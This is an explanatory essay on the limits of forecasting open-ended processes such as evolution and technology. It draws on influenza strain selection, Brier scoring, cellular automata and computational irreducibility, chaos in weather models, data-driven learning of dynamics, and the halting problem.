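# Can an AI system forecast open-ended evolution and technological change?

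## What forecasting an open-ended process means

An open-ended process is one that keeps producing novelty. The usual examples are biological evolution and technology, where species, genes, tools and machines appear that nobody had listed beforehand, and many of them change what can appear next. Biologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all asked how far anyone can forecast such a process. AI systems now make forecasts and are also among the things to forecast, so an AI system that predicts technology would have to predict its own successors.

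Forecasting is much harder when the possible outcomes can't be listed in advance. Twice a year the World Health Organization (WHO) chooses the viruses for the next seasonal influenza vaccine. Most of the vaccine takes six to eight months to develop, so WHO's experts have to judge about a year ahead which variant will dominate at the season's peak. They start from a list of circulating variants with known genetic sequences, and the next dominant variant will almost certainly descend from one of them. No such list exists for someone trying to forecast the main technology of 2126. A forecaster in 1926 could not have named the large language model as a candidate for 2026, because there was not yet a computer to run one.

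The flu forecast can be wrong even with a list. For the winter of 2025–26, WHO picked a vaccine virus from the J.2 branch of H3N2, the fastest-evolving seasonal subtype. In England, a newer branch, subclade K, was absent from 91 H3N2 samples taken from March to mid-May but appeared in 156 of 179 taken from late August to late October (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025, *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*). Subclade K differs from the vaccine strain by nine changes in haemagglutinin, a surface protein that antibodies recognise (Ikonen, Haveri and colleagues, 2026, *Reduced neutralising antibody responses*). It predominated across the northern hemisphere that winter (*Clinical outcomes during the 2025-2026 and 2024-2025 influenza seasons*).

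### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future, usually with a probability, that someone makes before the outcome is known and that others can score afterwards. Scoring requires a date and an event defined precisely enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), dated 27 February, meets part of this standard. It names an A/Darwin/1454/2025-like virus as the H3N2 component of egg-based vaccines for the 2026–27 northern season, and laboratories can compare that choice with the viruses they sequence over the winter. The recommendation gives no probability, so they cannot tell how confident WHO was.

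An older flu forecast shows how much the wording matters. Using data up to June 2017, *Incidence Prediction for the 2017-2018 Influenza Season in the United States* forecast a season led by H3N2, "of moderate severity", with a median incidence rate of 0.09 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.14. Anyone with the final counts can score the interval, but "moderate" is harder to score. *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* describes the same season as unusually long and severe, with over 900,000 hospitalisations and 80,000 deaths in the United States, yet a defender of the forecast could still argue about what "moderate" meant.

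For yes-or-no questions the commonest measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take two forecasts:

- H3N2 leads next winter: forecast 0.8, and it does. (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- A new clade passes half of all cases by June: forecast 0.3, and none does. (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

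The forecaster's Brier score is the average, 0.065. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. The term *q*(1 − *q*) remains even for a forecaster who knows the true chance exactly. A poor score can therefore come from a poor forecaster or from an event whose true chance was near 50%. One score alone cannot separate these causes, but comparing it with a better score from another forecaster on the same questions can.

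The Brier score also requires the possible outcomes to be fixed in advance. A forecaster can still use it for the technology of 2126 by listing fifty candidates and putting a probability of 0.9 on "something absent from this list". She can get a good score if the technology that emerges isn't on her list, but she gets no credit for naming it.

The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it looks, in time, steps or generations. Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, measured how much accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. They took H3N2 sequences from 2005 to 2019, ran a forecasting model as if from 3, 6, 9 and 12 months before each target date, and compared the results with what had circulated. The model predicted the future population share of each clade, a group of viruses with a recent common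 ancestor. The figures below are for clades that already held at least a tenth of the population, with sequences reaching the database about three months late on average, as they did before the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Horizon | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Median absolute error | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 6 months | 15 | 12 | 75 |
| 9 months | 19 | 12 | 79 |
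| 12 months | 20 | 12 | 78 |

The median forecast error stops rising at a horizon of six months. Beyond that, the mean error still rises because large misses become more common. Judging the model only by its typical forecast would therefore make longer horizons seem almost as reliable as six months.

### Four targets

People who disagree about whether evolution or technology is predictable often have different targets in mind. One may mean the exact outcome, such as a particular clade, genome, or design. Another may mean the kind of outcome, such as a flu season dominated by H3N2 of any clade. A third target is timing, and a fourth is an aggregate rate or trend, which sums or averages over many events.

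H3N2 influenza provides examples of all four: the rate of change, its kind, its timing and the exact outcome. Its haemagglutinin accumulates amino-acid substitutions at a fairly steady rate, which Huddleston and Bedford give as three to four a year. Ikonen and colleagues cite work that traced the major changes in how antibodies recognise H3N2 to seven positions in the protein. The timing is less regular. They put the average gap between new antigenic clusters, groups of strains that antibodies recognise in similar ways, at 3.3 years, but *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* reports that a dominant type can last anywhere from two to eight years, so the average is little help to someone who has to decide about next winter. When the model forecast the exact share a given clade would have in twelve months, it missed by as much as 78 percentage points. A forecaster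 can therefore be fairly confident of three or four substitutions over the coming year but have very little idea which clade will carry them.

These targets differ partly in grain, the level of detail at which the forecaster describes the outcome. A coarser forecast is usually easier to get right, but sometimes hardly worth making. For example, a model correctly predicted in June 2017 that H3N2 would be the leading flu subtype that winter. *Incidence Prediction for the 2017-2018 Influenza Season in the United States* notes that between 2003 and 2017, H3N2 led the winter in eight of the nine seasons in which it already led in late summer. A forecaster with September's data could therefore have made the same prediction without a model, though later than June. Forecasters deserve credit for what they add to a simple baseline like this.

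A forecast that sounds specific can still be coarse. In *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, a naive model that assumed no change over a year could often pick a single strain representative of the future population, but it could not forecast each clade's share of that population. Picking the strain was easier because it only had to lie near the middle of the future population.

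Success on one forecasting target need not carry over to another, even when the first is fully known. Experts missed the flu strain subclade K in February 2025, but by autumn it could be sequenced and no longer had to be forecast. Antibodies from infected ferrets recognised it poorly, and many scientists expected a bad season. Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* reported in July 2026 that the season was not especially bad. A study of blood from 243 people suggested that this was because most already had antibodies that recognised the virus, from years of earlier infections and vaccinations that laboratory ferrets never have. Kirsebom and colleagues had found early signs of this in November, when vaccine effectiveness against emergency visits and hospital admissions was in the usual range, at 72–75% in children and adolescents and 32–39% in adults.

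### Three kinds of process

A better forecaster could remove more of this difficulty for some processes than for others. The simplest case is a closed rule set, in which fixed rules act on a bounded state space (the set of all conditions the process could be in) and someone could describe both before the process starts. In chess, for example, every possible position belongs to a finite set, but the position forty moves from now can still be hard to predict. Some closed processes may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome with much less work than running the process.

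An unbounded system also has fixed rules but can keep reaching new states without limit, as a computer program could if its memory never ran out. In an open rule set, the rules or the kinds of things they act on change as the process runs. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the outcomes that interest him in this case "unprestatable", meaning that nobody could have listed even their kind beforehand.

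Writers on open-endedness often divide systems into two kinds, closed and open-ended. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, holds that a fixed dynamical system stays within a predefined space of possibilities however many paths it takes through that space, and that strong open-endedness requires the system to alter the effective rules by which it reaches future states. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) similarly distinguishes closed systems, which can be complex, from open-ended ones, which allow true novelty. This two-way division overlooks the fact that a predefined space can be infinite, which raises questions about long-run behaviour that a finite space does not. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that neither unbounded rewards nor an infinite set of actions is enough to make an environment open-ended for a learning agent,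 because the agent must also be able to keep acquiring useful information.

Real processes do not always fit one category. Haemagglutinin is a chain of several hundred amino acids, and with 20 amino acids to choose from there are 20ⁿ possible chains of length *n*. That number is huge but finite, and the possible chains include every future H3N2 haemagglutinin of the present length. Which of them spread depends on human immunity, which changes with each epidemic. A forecaster who models only the virus will therefore see the rules change from year to year. Adding everyone's antibodies to the modelled state makes the rules fixed but the state space vastly larger. Much of the disagreement about evolution and technology depends on whether widening a model in this way can always turn changing rules into fixed ones, which is itself disputed.

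### Open-endedness for an observer

The definitions so far describe the process alone. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds an observer. In its definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be organisms, papers, aircraft designs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time *t* uses a statistical model to predict the artifact at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the size of the observer's error by a measure chosen in advance. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

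Novelty means that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Stop the observer's education at any moment, pick any future artifact, and some still later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Pick any future artifact, and the observer will predict it better after seeing more of what came before it.

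A noisy television can be unpredictable without being open-ended, which shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. If the screen shows uniform random static, the observer gradually learns its distribution, and after that later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The expectation averages out the remaining randomness, so novelty fails. If someone instead keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary distribution, each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels give no information about the next one, so learnability fails.

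A process is open-ended if forecasts of it get worse as they reach further ahead and better as the forecaster sees more evidence, so "open-ended" does not mean "unpredictable". In the flu table, the average error from a given date grows with the horizon, and the average error for a given season shrinks as the forecaster gets closer to it and sees more sequences. The formal conditions begin with "for all", so twelve months of data on one virus cannot establish them. Oddly, the novelty condition sets no minimum on the increase in loss, so a process whose surprises grew by ever smaller amounts would still qualify. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* is stricter and requires an agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not approach zero.

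Hughes and colleagues also describe systems that are finitely open-ended, meaning that they produce novelty only up to some time horizon. One example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Someone watching its training sees new abilities for about a month, which is its time horizon. The novelty then levels off because the richness of the world and the size of the agent's network are limited.

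Because the loss depends on the observer, two observers can disagree about whether a process is open-ended and both be right. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, is open-ended for an expert, who finds its successive versions surprising and learns from them. It would not be open-ended for an oracle that already knew the optimal strategy and predicted only how often each version would beat that strategy, because no version would be novel to the oracle. The average player is surprised sooner than the expert, and at some point can no longer work out what the program is doing. Learnability then fails, and the program is no longer open-ended for the average player either.

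A stronger predictor may therefore find a process less open-ended than a weaker one does, even though the process is the same. If an AI system came to forecast technology much better than people can, technology would be less novel to it. But Hughes and colleagues point out that a system with a larger memory than ours might keep learning from a sequence long after human observers no longer could, and the sequence would then stay open-ended for longer for that system.

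One could object that this makes open-endedness a matter of opinion. They reply that the claim becomes measurable once the observer is fixed, and that the observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system, so nobody can pick a loss to get the verdict they want. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and agreement may take a long time. The choice of loss matters at least as much as the choice of observer, because it determines what the observer is trying to predict. Someone who scores predictions of H3N2 only on substitutions per year will stop being surprised after a few seasons of data, while a colleague who uses the same sequences and model but scores the clades'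 shares can still be surprised by another subclade like K.

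## Fixed rules and a bounded set of states

A process should be easiest to forecast when its rules are fixed and known and it has finitely many possible states. John Conway's Game of Life meets both conditions on a finite grid. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. A 10-by-10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, if its edges wrap round so that the top row borders the bottom row and the left column borders the right. No other state can occur, so the forecaster only has to work out which one occurs at each step.

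### Why a finite system must repeat

Run this grid for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and write down every state, including the first. The record has one more entry than there are states, so at least one state appears twice. The rules are fixed and involve no chance, so whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again. Every history is therefore a lead-in followed by an endless loop. If the state at step *s* first returns *p* steps later, then for every later step *t*

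$$x_t = x_{\,s + ((t-s) \bmod p)}.$$

The physicist Stephen Wolfram illustrates the point in *Systems of Limited Size and Class 2 Behavior* with a dot that moves among six positions. The point holds for any system of limited size with discrete parts and definite rules.

The formula gives a perfect forecast at any horizon, but only after someone has found the loop. A computer that ran a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states. Many Life patterns stop changing or settle into a short cycle long before that, but the proof doesn't show how to tell which ones.

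How soon a loop appears depends heavily on the rule. Wolfram's favourite test cases are even simpler than Life. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, numbered 0 to 255. Wolfram joined the ends of the row to make a ring, started from one black cell and measured how long each rule took to repeat. The table roughly extrapolates his growth rates from smaller rings to a ring of 100 cells.

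| Rule | Longest periods on a ring of *n* cells | Estimate for 100 cells | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | roughly *n*³ | 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | about 2^(0.63*n*) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | about 290 years |
| 45 | close to 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

So repetition sometimes helps with forecasting. Writers on unpredictability cite Rule 110 most often, but on a small ring with this starting row it would loop almost immediately.

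### Computational irreducibility

When the loop is out of reach, a forecaster needs some other shortcut. Rule 102 has a very good one. Each cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's, modulo two, with black as 1 and white as 0. After two steps the neighbour has entered the sum twice and cancels itself out, which leaves

$$a_i(2) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+2}(0).$$

The same cancellation happens at 4 steps, 8 steps, and every higher power of two. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calculates that finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates by simulation, while the shortcut only compares two cells of the first row, 1,024 places apart.

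A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut. Wolfram, who proposed the idea, contrasts it with chaos, where forecasting is hard because the forecaster lacks information about the starting state. An irreducible process is hard to forecast even for someone who knows the rules and the starting state exactly, because they still have to compute each step.

Wolfram conjectures that most processes that look complex are irreducible. But Moore and Pnin (1997), in *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones*, found that an idealised parallel computer can predict a wide variety of automata much faster than by simulating them, even though they lack rule 102's simple additive form. Wolfram knows of reducible systems whose behaviour doesn't look simple, but on the Wolfram Science site he says he strongly suspects that they are very rare. That is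 a guess, and how a process looks is a poor guide to whether it can be predicted without simulation. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, gives the example of Langton's ant, a marker that turns and flips the colour of squares as it crosses a grid. It wanders as if at random for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight track by repeating a 104-step pattern without end, which nobody would have expected from watching the first 9,000 steps.

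The strongest proved result about a single rule concerns rule 110, in which a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both neighbours are black, and every other cell stays the same. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of this rule is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Neary and Woods showed that rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, a standard model of step-by-step computation, with only a polynomial slowdown.

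If a computer with many processors could predict rule 110 in a time that grew only as a power of log *t*, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel method. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have no such method, but nobody has proved it. Moore and Nordahl (1997) likewise state in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* that, unless this belief is false, even highly parallel computers can't predict simple models of moving gas particles much faster than explicit simulation.

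Even if the belief is true, this falls well short of irreducibility. P-completeness would rule out a logarithmic parallel shortcut, but a parallel method that took √*t* steps could still exist. On a single processor, simulating *t* steps takes about *t*² cell updates, and P-completeness doesn't rule out a program that needs only *t*^1.5. The result concerns arbitrary starting rows, so a particular row may be easy to predict. It also describes how the work grows as rows and horizons lengthen. For a fixed ring of 100 cells, a program could in principle look up every answer in a finite but enormous table.

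*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes, from rule 110's ability to run any computation, that finding a later cell requires every step "without shortcuts". Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a stricter definition. A function is irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value must, on the way, produce approximations to all the earlier values that are close enough for a short further computation to recover the exact values. They prove that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation. But Zwirn wrote in 2023 that nobody had rigorously shown that rule 110 or Langton's ant meets the definition. In his notes on *P completeness*, Wolfram says he strongly suspects that rules 30 and 110 have no fast parallel shortcut, but that there is no known way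 to establish this for certain.

### Coarser questions

Even a proof of irreducibility would apply only to forecasts of the exact state, which people rarely need. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether coarser descriptions of Wolfram's 256 rules follow simpler rules.

They group the cells into blocks of *N* and calculate what each block becomes after *N* steps, given its two neighbouring blocks. This step loses no information. They then discard detail by merging some of the possible blocks under a single label, and test whether the labels alone determine what comes next. If two sets of blocks with the same labels ever lead to blocks with different labels, the attempt fails and they try another merger or another *N*. Otherwise, the labels follow an exact rule, and applying it to the labelled starting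 state gives the same result as running the original system and then labelling the outcome.

Their clearest success is rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. Each block of three cells is labelled 1 if all three are black and 0 otherwise. These labels follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both neighbours were black the step before. This gives an obvious shortcut, because a block is solid black after *t* coarse steps only if the 2*t* + 1 blocks centred on it all started solid black. Rule 146's small-scale patterns stay complicated, but anyone can predict how its large black regions shrink.

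Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Twelve of the 16 failures were rules 30, 45 and 106 with their mirror images and colour reversals, all of which produce random-looking patterns. The other four were rule 154 and its relatives, which behave more simply. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether the failures had a deeper cause or resulted only from limited computing power.

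The count of 240 includes every rule with some coarser description, even if that description is no easier to forecast. Rule 105, for example, turns into rule 150, which is about as complex. Other coarse descriptions are easy to forecast but carry almost no information. Rule 110 can never produce the five-cell block 01010, so if that block is labelled 1 and all others 0, every label is 0 after one step and stays 0. The forecast that 01010 will not appear is always correct, but it is useless for almost any purpose. When Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a richer description of rule 110 with six-cell blocks, they could only reduce 64 symbols to 63. Even rule 146's coarse forecast adds little when the starting row is random with half the cells black. A block is solid black after one coarse step only if nine cells in a row began black, which has a chance of 1 in 512, so always guessing "not solid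 black" would almost always be right.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues more boldly for coarse-graining, using the example of the air in a room. The molecules move chaotically, but pressure, volume and temperature obey the ideal gas law, and the paper concludes that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". This is too optimistic as a general claim. Pressure happens to be both predictable and what engineers want to know. The experiments with automata show that predictable coarse variables often exist, but these don't help a forecaster who needs to know something else. The same problem arises in evolution, where biologists can often predict a trait but not the mutation behind it.

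### The chaotic horizon

So far the forecaster has known the starting state exactly, which nobody does for the weather. Temperature and wind stay within bounds but vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and the counting argument for repetition no longer applies. A forecast starts from measurements with some error. In a chaotic system, a small initial error *δ*₀ grows on average by a constant factor per unit of time:

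$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where *λ* > 0 is the growth rate. Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *δ*(*T*) = Δ and solving for *T* gives the horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors double every two days, then *λ* = (ln 2)/2 per day and *T* = 2 log₂(Δ/*δ*₀) days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds 2 log₂ 1,000, or about twenty, days to *T*. Adding another twenty days requires another thousandfold improvement.

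Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this arithmetic to argue that there are limits no intellect can remove. Writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, they imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, but bound by the laws of physics. It would still have to work from imperfect measurements and theories, and outside forces and thermal noise would disturb whatever it was trying to predict. It could reduce some of this uncertainty, with logarithmic returns. But it could not remove quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify until it affects things people can see.

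Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still know how often it rains in that month. But even the statistics can become unpredictable if they drift chaotically or if the system can settle into several different patterns of behaviour. Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is thinner. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions, but they say it is still unsolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise.

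One commenter in the LessWrong thread *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a capable system would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain in three weeks can still mend the roof. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the limit on forecasting that a superintelligence would be weak, but it doesn't remove the limit. In the formula, intelligence can shrink *δ*₀ or pick a target with a larger Δ, but it can't change *λ*, which is a property of the system. The argument shows that the horizon is finite, but not how far off it is. Heninger and Johnson's figure of about ten days before weather simulations become useless describes the simulations of the time.

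### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasts of a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 model whose errors doubled every five days. Edward Lorenz gave a different and stronger reason in 1969. He argued that errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones, so finer measurement extends the forecast by less and less. Suppose the first halving of the initial error adds two days, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on. Endless halvings would then add four days in total. In the logarithmic formula, every halving adds the same amount of time, and only physical noise sets a final limit.

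Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. GraphCast was trained on atmospheric records from 1979 to 2015 to predict the weather six hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. Its calculations are differentiable, so a computer can work backwards from a forecast's error to find small changes in the starting state that would have reduced it. For each of 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, Vonich and Hakim compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state and reran the forecast, first over two days and then over steadily longer windows.

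The adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error at ten days than forecasts from the standard starting data, and the smallest reduction was 77%. At day 15 they were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts at day 5. In 61 cases optimised over 32 days, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern kept what meteorologists regard as useful skill until day 27.5, and some detectable skill until day 33.

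None of these runs was a forecast made before the outcome, because the method needs to know the weather up to 32 days ahead to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such states in real time is an open problem. Very little of the benefit looks usable in advance. When they added the average correction to the standard starting data, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. Most of the remaining benefit was specific to the day, and corrections for temperature and wind stopped resembling earlier ones within a day or two.

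The chaotic horizon appears in their calculations too. When they added slight noise to GraphCast's starting state, the differences between forecasts doubled about once a day. At that rate, forecasting ten days further ahead requires a starting error about a thousand times smaller, and twenty days further requires one about a million times smaller. Longer optimisation windows need ever finer adjustments to the starting state, finer than any existing network of satellites and weather stations can measure. They stopped the main set of optimisations at 14 days because 32-bit numbers lose that precision, and they used 64-bit numbers for the 32-day runs.

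The adjusted starting states may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere in 2020, or they may just compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its largest reduction in error was 21%, at four days, while GraphCast's error had fallen by 62% at the same horizon. Their earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar gains in both models, so the larger sample weakens the claim that the corrections carry over. The 21% may be an underestimate, because Pangu-Weather can't take in everything the optimisation adjusted, but it suggests that much of the gain is specific to GraphCast.

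Vonich and Hakim conclude that the corrections do some of each, but they could not determine the proportions. They also give reasons to think the optimisation isn't merely exploiting quirks of the network. On average, the corrections strengthen the Hadley circulation, the large overturning flow between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests the standard data understate. The corrections are about as large as ordinary measurement errors. The adjustable inputs also amount to only 1.6% of the numbers in the 32-day record they have to match, although this overstates the difficulty of matching it because successive six-hourly states are very similar. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather, contrary to Lorenz's argument.

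That conclusion seems premature. The version of GraphCast used here has grid cells one degree wide, too coarse for thunderstorms, and in the noise test it did not show the rapid growth of small-scale errors that Lorenz's argument relies on. Suppose a thunderstorm that nobody could have foreseen changes the large-scale weather on day 20. The optimisation uses data from day 20, so it may find a slightly wrong large-scale starting state that leads to the same result. A good fit would then not show that the information was available on day 0. A better test would be to choose starting states using only observations made by day 0 and measure how much forecast skill remains.

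### When the rules must be learned from data

GraphCast learned its rules from records, whereas the forecaster of an automaton is given them in advance. Learning the rules adds another source of error, and more data may not always remove it. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko examined when learning from data must eventually work and when no method can guarantee that it will.

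In their setting, a system moves from state *x*ₙ to *x*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₙ) by a fixed but unknown rule *F*. The learner sees pairs of states, each with the state one step later. The aim is to find the system's rhythms and rates of decay. Take some measurement *g*, such as the temperature at a point. The Koopman operator *K* turns it into the value it will have one step later:

$$[Kg](x) = g(F(x)).$$

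This operator is linear even when *F* is not, so it can have eigenvalues, as a matrix does. If a measurement *φ* satisfies *Kφ* = *λφ* (here *λ* is an eigenvalue, not the error growth rate), then *φ*(*x*ₙ) = *λ*ⁿ*φ*(*x*₀). For example, a quantity with *λ* = 0.9 per month will fall to about 8% of its present value in two years, which can be calculated without simulating the months between. Eigenvalues therefore provide a shortcut that an irreducible process lacks. The learner's target is a slightly wider set, the approximate point spectrum, which also includes values of *λ* for which the equation can be satisfied to any desired accuracy, even if not exactly.

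Colbrook and colleagues construct adversarial systems to show that a class of systems defeats every learner. They alter a system so that its spectrum changes but it keeps its structure and still fits the data so far. A method that has almost settled on an answer can then be wrong about the altered system. They find two basic obstacles. For maps that rearrange a disk without changing areas, long-run averages can converge arbitrarily slowly, so the learner can't tell when it has enough data. For smooth reversible maps on an interval, the learner can't reliably tell temporary behaviour from long-run behaviour.

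For either class, no sequence of deterministic algorithms converges to the right spectrum for every system, even with unlimited data. Randomised algorithms can't guarantee a chance of convergence above 50%. The University of Cambridge describes this as 50/50 even with infinite data, but the 50% is a worst-case limit on finding the spectrum across a whole class of systems, not the chance that any given prediction is right. A method that never finds the spectrum may still predict the next step well.

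Some of these problems become solvable if the learner takes several limits in a fixed order. A running average needs only one limit, because it approaches the true average as the learner collects more observations. For other problems, the learner must first let the number of observations go to infinity while tracking a fixed set of measurements, and only then enlarge that set. No general rule for increasing both at once works for every system. Colbrook and colleagues classify problems by the number of successive limits they need.

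| What the learner knows about the system | Limits needed to find the spectrum |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and its smoothness has a known bound | 1 |
| Its smoothness has a known bound | 2 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| Only that it is continuous | 3 |

Each missing piece of knowledge adds a limit that the learner must take. A real learner never completes even the first, so when a problem needs two or three, there is no general guarantee that a larger dataset will bring the answer closer. Finite state spaces are the easy case because the operator becomes an ordinary matrix, and one algorithm converges at a known rate. But some questions stay hard in well-behaved systems. Even for smooth, volume-preserving maps on a torus, a learner needs two limits to decide whether any eigenvalue other than 1 exists.

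Colbrook and colleagues used the same analysis to build algorithms that discard unreliable eigenvalues, and tested them on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. A standard method produced many spurious eigenvalues. Using error bounds, the researchers identified 17 reliable ones, which described the average ice cover, its yearly cycle and a slow decline concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. The decline has a decay time of 233 months, or about 19 years.

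They then predicted which places would have open water one to six months ahead, for 2012 to 2020. For forecasts more than one month ahead, their method was more accurate than both IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physics-based model from Europe's main weather centre. Training it took less than a second on a laptop, compared with more than a day on a graphics processor for IceNet.

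This is good evidence that knowing which patterns to trust can matter more than a larger network. It doesn't show that the Arctic meets the theorems' conditions, which are a fixed rule and a full view of the state. Satellite images of ice leave out the ocean and air that melt it, and the climate is warming. Forecasts were also much less accurate in summer, when melting depends on ice thickness, which maps of ice cover don't show. Colbrook and colleagues expect atmospheric chaos and noisy observations to limit such forecasts no matter how much data is collected.

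## Fixed rules and an unlimited set of states

The Game of Life must eventually repeat itself on a finite grid, but not necessarily on an infinite one, where a pattern can keep growing or moving into empty space. Each step is still easy to compute, so a forecaster with enough time can work out the pattern at step one million or any other given step. Questions with no deadline, such as whether a pattern will ever die out, are harder. Running the pattern long enough will show that it dies, if it does, but may never show that it survives forever, because a pattern that is alive after a billion steps might still die later.

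A proof can sometimes settle it instead, but no single method works for every pattern. This follows from a result about computer programs.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The usual proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction.

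1. Suppose someone has written a checker, a program that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Build a second program, Contrary, around the checker. Contrary takes the text of a program P and uses the checker to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If the report is "stops", Contrary loops forever. If the report is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
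3. Give Contrary its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary stops, Contrary loops forever. If the checker reports that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Particular cases can still have known answers. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so we know the program would run forever. But settling this one case required new mathematics, and Turing's result implies that no fixed set of methods can determine whether each possible program stops.

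### Whether a Life pattern dies out

Some Life patterns are trivial to forecast. Martin Gardner points out in *The Game of Life, Part I* that a single live cell or any pair vanishes at the first step. Conway conjectured that no pattern could grow forever. Gardner noted that a "gun", a pattern that repeatedly shoots out moving objects, would disprove this, and Bill Gosper found one in November 1970, according to Esolang's *Game of Life*. It fires gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. By 1982 Conway had shown that a finite number of live cells can form a universal computer, which can run any program.

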